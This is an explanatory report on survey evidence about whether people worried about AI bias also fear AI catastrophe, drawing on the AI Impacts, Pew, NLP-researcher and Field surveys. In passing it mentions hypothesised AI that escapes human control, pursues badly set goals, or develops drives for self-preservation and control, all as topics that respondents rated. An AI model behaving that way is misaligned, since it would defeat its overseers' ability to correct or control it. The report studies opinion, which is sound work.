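# Do people who worry about AI bias also worry about AI catastrophe? The survey evidence

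## The two-camp claim and how a survey could test it

Many people fear harms that existing artificial intelligence (AI) systems already cause, such as a biased hiring program, a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match, or a flood of fabricated news. Others fear that future systems will escape human control and kill a great many people, perhaps everyone. The academic field of AI ethics grew up around the first set of fears, and AI safety around the second. This report uses "ethics concerns" for worries about bias, privacy loss, misinformation, inequality and job loss, and "safety concerns" for worries about loss of control over advanced AI, mass catastrophe or human extinction. Safety researchers also refer to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches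 or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

According to the two-camp claim, people worried about AI divide into an ethics group and a safety group, each with little concern for the other's issues. In 2022 the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year at OpenAI working on safety, said that the two communities "despise each other" and compared them to the rival Judean fronts in a Monty Python film. The mathematician Häggström (2024) repeats the comparison in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and finds it more accurate than he would like. But people can despise each other and still worry about the same things, so the comparison does not test the claim about their concerns.

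### The stereotypes and the pause letter

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the two stereotypes and rejects them. The stereotypical ethics researcher cares mainly about social harms such as bias, inequality and the mistreatment of workers, traces them to human prejudice and unequal institutions, and thinks the recent excitement about AI is unjustified. The stereotypical safety researcher worries mainly that a powerful AI with the wrong goals will cause human extinction, treats this as a technical problem, and thinks the excitement is justified. They also draw on effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources, and on longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future matter as much as people today.

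Each stereotype includes a view of the other camp's concerns. Ethics researchers supposedly think that uncontrollable AI is nearly impossible and that talking about it diverts money and attention from real harms (the distraction hypothesis, which experimenters have since tested). Safety researchers supposedly think that bias is minor compared with extinction, and that working only on algorithmic harms is pointless while the risk of extinction remains.

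Häggström expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls come overwhelmingly from the ethics side, and that the safety researchers he talks to almost never object to ethics work itself. He says he sympathizes more with the safety side, so his impression of who complains more should carry somewhat less weight. One of his examples, which is useful regardless of his sympathies, is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called the replacement of humans as the "apex intelligence" a more serious threat than bias, and in the same sentence called bias and discrimination urgent.

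The dispute became news in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter warned of "loss of control of our civilization", and its first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models. That paper's authors objected. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that co-author Timnit Gebru founded, calls the harms of AI "real and present". Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring "active harms" is a privilege some people lack.

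The documents fit the stereotypes less well than the account so far. The letter raises propaganda and the automation of all jobs alongside loss of control. Its critics, whom Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes at length, endorsed several of its recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers among its worries and described present and future harms as "not mutually exclusive challenges". A public statement is weak evidence of concern, though, because an organisation gives up nothing by naming a harm.

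Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sent 143 emails to early signatories and received 37 contributions for *Why They're Worried*. A large majority of the respondents did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. They talked about misinformation, bad actors, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Some did fear catastrophe, and one argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build powerful AI. The sample is small and self-selected, and it includes only people who signed. Still, treating a signature as proof that someone belonged to a safety camp would have misclassified most of these 37 respondents.

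Bristow and colleagues conclude that views on AI are varied. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the power of AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, and many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Other groups, such as security professionals and open-source developers, belong to neither camp. The left and the right each include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not. Bristow and colleagues do concede one root difference, over how likely uncontrollable AI is. Their evidence consists of examples and maps drawn by commentators, which is enough to show that exceptions exist, but finding out how common they are requires counting.

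### Three versions of the claim

What to count depends on which claim is at stake, and "two camps" can mean at least three things.

In the *exclusive-concern* version of the two-camp claim, people worry about AI bias or AI catastrophe, but not both. To test this, a survey has to ask the same respondents about both kinds of harm and report how many worry about both, only bias, only catastrophe, or neither. If this version is true, few of the people who worry about either harm will worry about both.

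In the *different-priorities* version, people hold both worries but rank them differently. Hinton, for example, calls both bias and takeover urgent but puts takeover first. A researcher could test this version by having respondents rank the harms, or by subtracting each person's rating of one harm from their rating of the other. The size of the gap matters as well as its direction. If 55% of respondents put bias first and 45% put catastrophe first, the population might consist of two camps with strong and opposite views, or of people who only slightly prefer one answer to the other.

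On the *separate-communities* version, people share similar concerns but work apart. Attitude questions cannot settle this, because the claim is about who works with whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses the right kind of data, tracing which researchers write papers together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares what the two fields' papers discuss and how often they engage with each other. Neither kind of record shows what a researcher worries about. A fairness specialist may fear extinction but not know how to work on it. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) points out that some groups study current applications because they think advanced AI is too hard to predict. That is a judgement about what work is useful, and people who make it may still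 fear advanced AI.

If people in each camp worry about only one of the two risks, the camps will also have different priorities, since each person will rank their only worry first. But people can have different priorities while worrying about both risks, and separate communities could exist whether or not their members differ in either way. Evidence for one version of the two-camp claim is therefore not necessarily evidence for another.

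### Why two percentages do not reveal overlap

Most polls publish a separate percentage for each harm, which leaves the *overlap*, the share of respondents who hold both concerns, largely unknown. Suppose that in a hypothetical poll, 80% of respondents worry about biased AI and 40% worry about an AI catastrophe. These figures would not show that respondents split into a large ethics camp and a smaller safety camp, because everyone who worries about catastrophe could also worry about bias.

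Only 20% of these respondents are unworried about bias. Even if every one of them fears a catastrophe, they make up just half of the 40% who do, so the other half must hold both concerns. The overlap is therefore at least 20%. It cannot exceed 40%, because everyone who holds both concerns is among those who fear a catastrophe. If the two concerns are independent, meaning that knowing a person's answer about one gives no clue to the other, then 80% of the 40% hold both, which is 32% of the whole sample. In general, if shares p and q of the respondents hold two concerns:

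max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ overlap ≤ min(p, q)

Here "max" takes the larger of the two values in the brackets and "min" the smaller.

| Invented case: 80% and 40% | Both | Bias only | Catastrophe only | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% | −0.61 |
| Independent concerns | 32% | 48% | 8% | 12% | 0 |
| Largest possible overlap | 40% | 40% | 0% | 20% | +0.41 |

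Even with the smallest overlap these percentages permit, which is the closest they come to two camps, half of the people who fear a catastrophe also worry about bias. With the largest overlap, everyone who fears a catastrophe also worries about bias, so there is no separate safety camp. A press release would report the same two percentages in either case.

If a survey reports only the total for each concern, high totals can still refute exclusive concern. For example, if 90% of the sample hold one concern and 70% the other, at least 60% must hold both. Low totals can't confirm exclusive concern, because with 30% and 20% the overlap could be anything from zero to 20%.

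### Correlation, factor and latent class

The last column of the table gives the *correlation*, a number from −1 to +1 that shows whether people who score high on one question tend to score high (positive) or low (negative) on another. This is different from overlap. If the overlap in the invented case is 30%, three quarters of the people who fear a catastrophe also worry about bias, so the public hardly looks divided. Yet the correlation is slightly negative, about −0.10, because four fifths of the whole sample worry about bias. A correlation compares people with one another and does not measure how worried they are overall.

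If 80% of people worry about ethics and 40% about safety, the correlation cannot rise above 0.41 even when everyone worried about safety is also worried about ethics. A moderate correlation between yes-or-no answers may therefore reflect complete overlap. Excluding people with neither concern, on the grounds that the two-camp claim is about worried people, can also mislead. In the independent case, this lowers the correlation from 0 to about −0.35, although no one's views have changed, because anyone left in the sample who lacks one concern must hold the other. A study of activists or letter-signers can produce an apparent trade-off in this way.

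When a survey asks about many harms, researchers often look for *factors*, which are unobserved traits, such as general worry about AI, inferred from answers that rise and fall together. If a single factor explains most of the answers, people differ mainly in how much they worry. Finding separate ethics and safety factors is not by itself evidence of two camps, because people who score high on one may also score high on the other, just as pupils who are good at vocabulary are often good at arithmetic. Evidence for two camps depends on how the two factors correlate.

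Latent class analysis groups people, whereas factor analysis groups questions. A *latent class* is a group of respondents with similar patterns of answers, which a statistical model finds without the researcher defining it in advance. When the answers are scales, it is usually called a latent profile. Within each class, the answers should no longer predict one another, because class membership accounts for the patterns in the data. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies the method to a large American survey by the Pew Research Center and finds four classes. The exclusive-concern version of the two-camp claim predicts one class with high concern about ethics and low concern about safety, and another with the reverse. Classes whose members worry a little, somewhat or a lot about everything would count against it, however many such classes the model finds.

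### Rating questions and forced choices

All of these statistics depend on the format of the survey questions. A *rating question* lets respondents rate their concern about each harm separately. In a *forced-choice question*, respondents must pick or rank harms, so choosing one leaves less room for another, and the format alone tends to make the answers look opposed.

Researchers who study political and social values have argued for decades about whether respondents should rate or rank items. In one exchange recounted by Hino and Imai (2008), critics of ranking preferred ratings because respondents can judge each item independently, and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart replied that ratings create or inflate positive correlations between items. Krosnick and Alwin, in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, attribute part of the problem to respondents who avoid hard choices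 by rating everything alike. Using a 1980 American survey, Alwin and Krosnick found in *The measurement of values in surveys* that the two formats gave similar results for which values people prized most overall but different results for which values went together in the same person.

The two-camp claim is about how people's ratings of bias and extinction correlate. A positive correlation is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because a few people ticking "very concerned" for every item will help to produce one. A negative correlation would be stronger evidence, because it would have appeared even though the format pushes ratings toward a positive one.

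### Sorting the harms

Anyone designing such a survey also has to decide which harms belong to which camp, and the line is partly arbitrary. Bristow and colleagues note that biased policing is clearly a safety issue for the person being arrested. Prunkl and Whittlestone find that people usually conflate four scales when they talk about "near-term" and "long-term" issues: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. A harm can be near-term on one scale and long-term on another. For example, today's algorithms might entrench inequality for generations.

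Job loss counts as an ethics concern below, consistent with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that AI's effects on labour feature much more prominently in ethics papers than in safety papers. This classification is imperfect, since the pause letter mentions the automation of all jobs alongside the replacement of humanity.

Misuse is harder to place. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find growing attention to malicious use in both fields, and the term covers everything from faked phone voices to engineered pathogens. Questions about mass-casualty attacks therefore count as safety questions, those about deepfakes count as ethics questions, and those about unspecified "misuse" count as neither. Concentrated power also belongs to neither group. The Stochastic Parrots authors accuse AI companies of "rapidly centralizing power", the Future of Life Institute lists concentrated economic power among the harms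 it wants addressed, and several of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed raised it without prompting from any ethics camp. A survey that classes misuse or concentrated power as a safety concern will find more people with both kinds of concern than one that asks only about extinction, even if the respondents are the same.

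## Surveys in which AI researchers rate several harms

In October 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts asked AI researchers to rate how much concern eleven possible developments deserved, including deepfakes, biased hiring, engineered viruses and a powerful AI with badly set goals.

AI Impacts collected the names of people who published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found working email addresses for 18,459 of them and offered them $50 to take part. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, and 95% of those reached the end. To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave most questions to random subsets of the sample, and 1,345 people rated the scenarios.

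Respondents rated the concern each scenario deserved over the next thirty years as none, a little, substantial or extreme. The table follows the order in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), from most to least extreme concern. The percentages combine "substantial" and "extreme" answers.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern | Kind of concern |
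|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | Ethics |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion | 79% | Ethics |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | Neither |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | Ethics |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | Safety |
| Biased AI makes unjust situations worse, for example in hiring | over 30% | Ethics |
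| A powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | over 30% | Safety |
| People spend less time with other humans | over 30% | Neither |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% | Ethics |
| AI with the wrong goals becomes powerful and reduces the human role in decisions | over 30% | Safety |
| Near-full automation makes people struggle to find meaning | over 30% | Ethics |

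Concern varies widely across the ethics issues. Almost all respondents worry about false information, but fewer than half worry about economic powerlessness. Grace and colleagues suggest that the low figure may partly reflect the question's harsh wording, which describes near-full automation, a much more extreme scenario than the job losses pollsters usually ask about. They also point out that a high rating may mean a respondent thinks a scenario is likely, disastrous, or both.

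Their text gives no exact percentage for five of the scenarios, including bias and both kinds of misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people want). None of the five can exceed 71%, the figure for inequality, which is the fifth highest. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) counted six scenarios that more than half of respondents found substantially or extremely concerning. Five of those are the ones at 71% or above, so at most one of the scenarios without an exact percentage passed 50%. Bias and a catastrophe from misaligned AI therefore can't both have done so.

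### How far the worries must overlap

Because the same people rated every scenario, the overlap formula applies. Take false information (86%) and dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses (73%). At least 86 + 73 − 100 = 59% of respondents must have found both concerning, and at most 73% can have. So at least four in five of the researchers who worried about dangerous groups also worried about false information, and for this pair the exclusive-concern version of the two-camp claim is wrong. (These bounds could be off by a point or two, because AI Impacts left out between 2 and 22 people per scenario who said they did not understand it.)

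Most respondents who were concerned about a catastrophe from misaligned AI also worried about false information. This matters because a defender of the claim could reply that engineered viruses are a matter of human misuse, and that the real dividing line is AI that escapes human control. Only 14% of respondents had little or no concern about false information, while over 30% were concerned about a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Even if all of the 14% feared misaligned AI, more than half of the people with that fear would still worry about false information.

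The reverse is much less certain. Among researchers worried about false information, the share who also fear a misaligned-AI catastrophe could be as low as about 19% or as high as 83%, depending on the missing figure and on how individual researchers combined their answers. The public argument is mostly about bias and misaligned AI, but the published totals put almost no limit on the overlap between those two concerns, which could even be zero.

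Nor do the totals fix the correlations. For false information and dangerous groups, the correlation could lie anywhere from −0.25 to +0.66.

AI Impacts has put the anonymised responses online, so a researcher could answer all this with a few lines of code, but nobody appears to have published the result. Grace and colleagues do not report correlations between scenarios. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and released his code, but he was studying how to combine forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones.

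### Extinction estimates and support for safety research

AI Impacts also asked for probabilities. Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Nearly all respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

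| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

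In the second row, people asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than people asked about extinction from AI advances in general. The narrower outcome can't be more probable, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. The samples are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning a mechanism seems to have made extinction easier to imagine.

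The probability estimates can still be combined with the scenario ratings. Overall, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts chose the scenario raters at random, so about 58% of them should have done so too, and 86% of them were concerned about false information, such as deepfakes. At least 44% or so must therefore fall into both groups, which is at least three quarters of those who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Researchers who give extinction a 5% chance may differ in how much they worry about it, but they don't dismiss the risk.

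When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, 36% of 1,329 respondents said "more", 34% said "much more", and only 8% wanted less. This is weaker evidence of safety concerns than it seems, because the question defined safety research as any research mainly aimed at minimising the risks of AI, with examples ranging from making algorithms easier to interpret to studying long-term existential risks. As an experiment, AI Impacts added work on bias in AI models to the examples shown to half of the respondents. This might have changed their support if many researchers had seen bias and safety as rival causes. It made no detectable difference (p = 0.56), though respondents could easily have missed one extra example in a list.

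Another set of questions covered concern and priority separately. Respondents read a summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell of why a highly capable AI might pursue its assigned goal in ways that people would hate. Of the 1,322 who judged the argument, 54% said the problem it described was very important or among the most important in the field. But only 31% thought the problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it was less valuable. Many researchers evidently take the problem seriously without wanting to put it first. This is consistent with the different-priorities version of the two-camp claim but not with the exclusive-concern version.

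All of these figures date from October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and opinion in the field can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024. In October 2025 its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote that the results were "coming soon", but as of May 2026 AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog.

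### The dispute over framing and funding

The extinction estimates made headlines in January 2024, and several researchers objected. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he disliked having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He said that the extinction questions specify no mechanism and that such vague talk distracts from more urgent problems.

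*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) makes a related complaint, arguing that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. It says this hides uncertainty and disagreement, and leaves no room for other ways of framing risk or concern. The team, based at University College London, ran its own survey asking researchers for their single biggest worry.

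These criticisms have some force against the extinction estimates. Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the question on long-run effects, but not to the three direct questions about extinction, which do not tell respondents to assume anything. The doubt about forecasting applies to all four questions. Besides the odd result for loss of control, Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023). College graduates in that experiment estimated existential risk from AI to be nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning.

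Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that someone who means one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that nobody else, to her knowledge, has observed so large an effect. This reasonably answers the idea that 5% is just a clumsy way of writing "almost never", but it doesn't make the forecasts reliable, and she doesn't claim that they are. She defends publishing them because people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and even rough guesses can refute that. She also concedes that the phrase about disempowerment makes it unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction.

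Most of these objections do not apply to the scenario ratings. Respondents did not have to forecast anything or assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. According to Grace, half of the sample answered questions about risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction, so the extinction questions could not have influenced those answers. Respondents rated eleven concerns and could add their own, so the complaint by O'Donovan and colleagues that the survey allows no alternative framing of concern is wrong about this part of it. Van Erven's complaint about vagueness still partly applies, because "goals not set right, causing a catastrophe" leaves it largely unclear how the catastrophe would happen.

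Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey. Scientific American describes Open Philanthropy as a promoter of effective altruism and reports that AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement, told the magazine that some people in AI are uncomfortable with a focus on existential risk that they think comes at the expense of other issues. Grace answers that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. She has also written a piece on the counterarguments to the case that AI will cause extinction.

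Her first answer misses part of the worry, since people who already share their funders' outlook can write questions that reflect it without trying to please anyone. The number of extinction questions may well reflect such an outlook, and so might the choice of scenarios, which includes three safety concerns but nothing specifically about privacy. But a bias towards existential risk would poorly explain why deepfakes were rated highest and a misaligned-AI catastrophe came seventh.

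Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", pointed out that AI Impacts did not recruit from FAccT or AIES, the leading conferences on AI ethics. This is probably the most serious problem with the ratings. If a group of researchers cares about bias and dismisses extinction, one would look for them at those conferences. The survey can therefore provide evidence against the two-camp claim among authors at large machine-learning venues, but it may miss many of the people the claim describes.

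Grace defends the sample mainly by looking at who replied, not whom AI Impacts invited. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought about them little or very little gave the same 5% median for extinction as everyone else. Safety enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have produced the median, but this evidence can't show what ethics specialists would have answered.

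Some people may also stay away because of the dispute itself. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take the survey a link for explaining why. Only twelve did, but two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including "long-term" risks getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace takes the opposite view, telling Scientific American that "the different concerns all add together as an emphasis to be careful." Her survey data could show whether respondents who worry more about one harm also worry more about the others.

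### Pew's comparison of AI experts with the public

The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts and compared their answers with those of US adults on harms including deepfakes, misinformation, job displacement, bias and the loss of human connection. Pew did not list loss of control or extinction, so the comparison cannot show whether experts who worry about bias also worry about catastrophe.

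Pew Research Center's survey again shows that people can worry about one present harm without worrying as much about another. Experts and the public were both highly concerned about AI spreading inaccurate information, but the public was more worried than experts about losing human connection and about job loss, which left more than half of the public extremely or very concerned. An expert who worries little about job loss may therefore be as alarmed about misinformation as anyone else, and calling that expert a member or an opponent of the ethics camp would hide the difference between the two views.

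Experts were far more enthusiastic about AI overall, but both groups wanted more personal control over it and worried that government regulation would fall short.

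## How individual researchers' answers fit together

AI Impacts did not report how its respondents' worries correlate, but a few other surveys include analyses of how each person's answers fit together. The most informative is a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language.

### Who finds a catastrophe plausible

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that asked people in the field whether they agreed with 32 contested statements, and how many of their colleagues they expected to agree. In May and June of that year, 480 people completed the questionnaire. The published percentages cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. They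 were a non-random sample of about 5% of the people who qualified. The team recruited through mailing lists, conference flyers, personal emails and Twitter, and Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members.

Respondents judged whether decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. Some respondents said they would have agreed with wording less extreme than nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues think 36% understates how many were seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. The figure could also overstate concern, since people can find a catastrophe plausible without worrying about it much.

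Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among respondents who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority in NLP (53%). These groups are the most exposed to bias, so one would expect the opposite result if people who care about present harms tended to dismiss catastrophe. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may doubt people's ability to manage dangerous future technology because present technology has already harmed them disproportionately.

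Women were also more likely than men to call the carbon footprint of large models a major concern (78% against 51%) and to think it unethical to release a system that is easy to misuse (74% against 53%). But group averages can't show whether the same women gave all three answers, and the sample included only about 80 women.

Respondents who were optimistic about the field were also less likely to find a catastrophe plausible. Most respondents (87%) expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world. Of these optimists, 32% found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of the pessimists. The correlation is only about −0.2 because there were so few pessimists. For the same reason, most of those who found a catastrophe plausible were optimists. Michael and colleagues suggest that these people may expect benefits large enough to outweigh even a threat to civilization. They may also have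 taken "plausible" to mean something well short of likely.

Contrary to the stereotypes, researchers who thought NLP would do no good were more likely to take catastrophe seriously than those who were enthusiastic about the field. The survey did not collect the pessimists' reasons, which may have had little to do with ethics.

### Misuse, carbon and regulation

The questionnaire's ethics section had no direct question about how much respondents worried about bias, misinformation or privacy. The closest statements were about misuse, carbon, government regulation, and systems that predict inner characteristics such as emotions or sexual orientation. Under the sorting rules used here, unspecified misuse is neither an ethics nor a safety concern, and regulation is not a harm. So the survey is an imperfect test, though better than most.

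Michael and colleagues used Spearman correlations, which depend only on the rank order of the answers. They list the twenty strongest correlations between statements from different sections of the questionnaire. The weakest on the list have an absolute value of 0.28, and the catastrophe statement does not appear, so its correlation with each ethics statement must lie between about −0.28 and +0.28. Fear of catastrophe was therefore not strongly correlated with these ethical views, either positively or negatively.

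This limit says more about overlap than one might expect. Going by the totals alone, anywhere from none to all of the people who found a catastrophe plausible could have been concerned about carbon. But if two yes-or-no answers have shares p and q and a correlation of r, then:

overlap = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

For catastrophe, p is 0.36, and for carbon, q is 0.60. The first term, pq, is the overlap if the two answers are independent, here 21.6% of respondents. With r between −0.28 and +0.28, the second term adds or subtracts at most 6.6 percentage points. Between 15% and 28% of respondents therefore held both views, or 42% to 78% of those who found a catastrophe plausible. The table repeats the calculation for the other statements. The ranges are approximate because the published correlations come from graded answers, from "disagree" to "agree", rather than yes-or-no answers.

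| Statement | Agreement among all respondents | Possible agreement among those who found a catastrophe plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a system that is easy to misuse is unethical | 59% | 41–77% |
| Building systems to predict people's psychological characteristics is inherently unethical | 48% | 29–67% |
| The carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern | 60% | 42–78% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 23–59% |

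At the low end of the ranges, about two in five of the people who took catastrophe seriously also thought carbon should be a major concern, and about as many objected to releasing systems that are easy to misuse. Both figures would be near zero if the strict version of the two-camp claim were true, with each person worrying about only one kind of harm. The ranges don't show whether these people cared somewhat more or less about carbon than their colleagues did.

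All the statements in the section on AGI and major risks correlated positively with one another. People who found a catastrophe plausible were therefore more likely than others to think that automation could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a view that 73% of all respondents held. This is at best indirect evidence that they worried about jobs, since some may have looked forward to the change.

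### What the principal component analysis found

To look for broader patterns, Michael and colleagues used principal component analysis, which condenses a long list of answers into a few scores. Each score, called a component, is a weighted sum of a person's answers. The first component uses the weights that spread people's scores out as much as possible. Each later component does the same with the variation that remains, so scores on different components do not correlate with one another. The analysis covered 101 items per person, including demographic details such as gender and type of employer.

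For each of the three largest components, the table shows the team's name and the five views with the largest weights.

| Component | Share of variation | Views that go together (weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling Maximalism | 11.7% | Language models can understand language (0.36); so can models that also take in images or other data (0.29); carbon is not a major concern (0.29); the field does not focus too much on scale (0.28); linguistic theory is not necessary (0.26) |
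| Concern about Fast Progress | 5.5% | AGI should be a priority for NLP researchers (0.48); recent work is moving towards AGI (0.38); releasing systems that are easy to misuse is unethical (0.28); carbon is a major concern (0.26); automation could bring revolutionary change (0.24) |
| Deep Learning Pessimism | 5.2% | Research on explainable models is on the wrong track (0.33); so is research on interpreting opaque ones (0.32); most NLP research is of dubious scientific value (0.28); an AI catastrophe is plausible (0.25); NLP will not have a good effect on the world (0.23) |

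Scaling Maximalism is the component that comes closest to dividing researchers into two camps. High scorers are impressed by large models and relaxed about their carbon footprint. Low scorers doubt that the models understand anything, think the field focuses too much on size, and worry about carbon. "Stochastic Parrots" takes roughly the same view as the low scorers. But neither catastrophe nor the importance of AGI is among the five views with the largest weights. The component mainly separates enthusiasts for large models from sceptics, and an enthusiast may have no safety concerns.

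Concern about Fast Progress combines worries that, according to the two-camp claim, belong to different groups of people. High scorers think the field should pay attention to AGI, and they also object to easy misuse and worry about carbon emissions. O'Donovan and colleagues later found a similar combination among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable. These researchers were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, and also more likely to name privacy.

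There are two reasons for caution about this component. First, the statement about AGI mentioned its benefits as well as its risks, so people could have agreed out of interest rather than fear. Second, all five views in the table are agreements with a statement, so anyone inclined to agree with survey statements in general would score high. This habit could account for part of the pattern.

The catastrophe statement has one of the five largest weights only in Deep Learning Pessimism, where it appears alongside doubts about the quality of the field's research. Some respondents who held both views may have feared AI because they thought their colleagues did not know what they were doing, rather than because the technology works so well, which is the stereotypical safety researcher's reason.

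No single component explains much of the variation in answers. Scaling Maximalism explains 12%, and it takes 34 components to explain 80%. Michael and colleagues conclude that "individuals cannot be cleanly split into these camps", meaning optimists and pessimists about language models. Their conclusion probably applies more strongly to ethics and safety, since that division is harder to find in their data.

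They also warn that some answers may show which camp a person identifies with more than what the person believes. This is a reasonable worry about the percentages. But answering out of loyalty should make the camps look more distinct than they are, so it is a poor explanation for correlations this weak.

Respondents overestimated how common one of the best-known positions was. On average, they guessed that 47% of their colleagues thought scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did.

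The survey closed about five months before ChatGPT came out. By the time Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) published the peer-reviewed version in July 2023, the pause letter had already started a public argument about losing control of AI. The percentages are now out of date, and the links between opinions may have changed as well.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

A more recent survey seems at first to have found a much cleaner division. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that AI experts fall into two groups, one that sees AI as a "controllable tool" and one that sees it as an "uncontrollable agent". ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

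Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey. About 10%, or 111 people, replied. Roughly two thirds of them were academics and 9% were safety researchers. The safety researchers' average ratings for all nine survey statements are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the averages come from only seven people.

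The nine statements came from 42 earlier interviews in which AI experts had responded to arguments about existential risk. Respondents rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Field then drew a network that linked two statements if the answers to them correlated at 0.25 or more (p < 0.05). Three beliefs went together on the "tool" side: future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off if they behave badly, and warnings of catastrophe are generally overstated. People on this side also wanted AGI sooner. On the "agent" side, people who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

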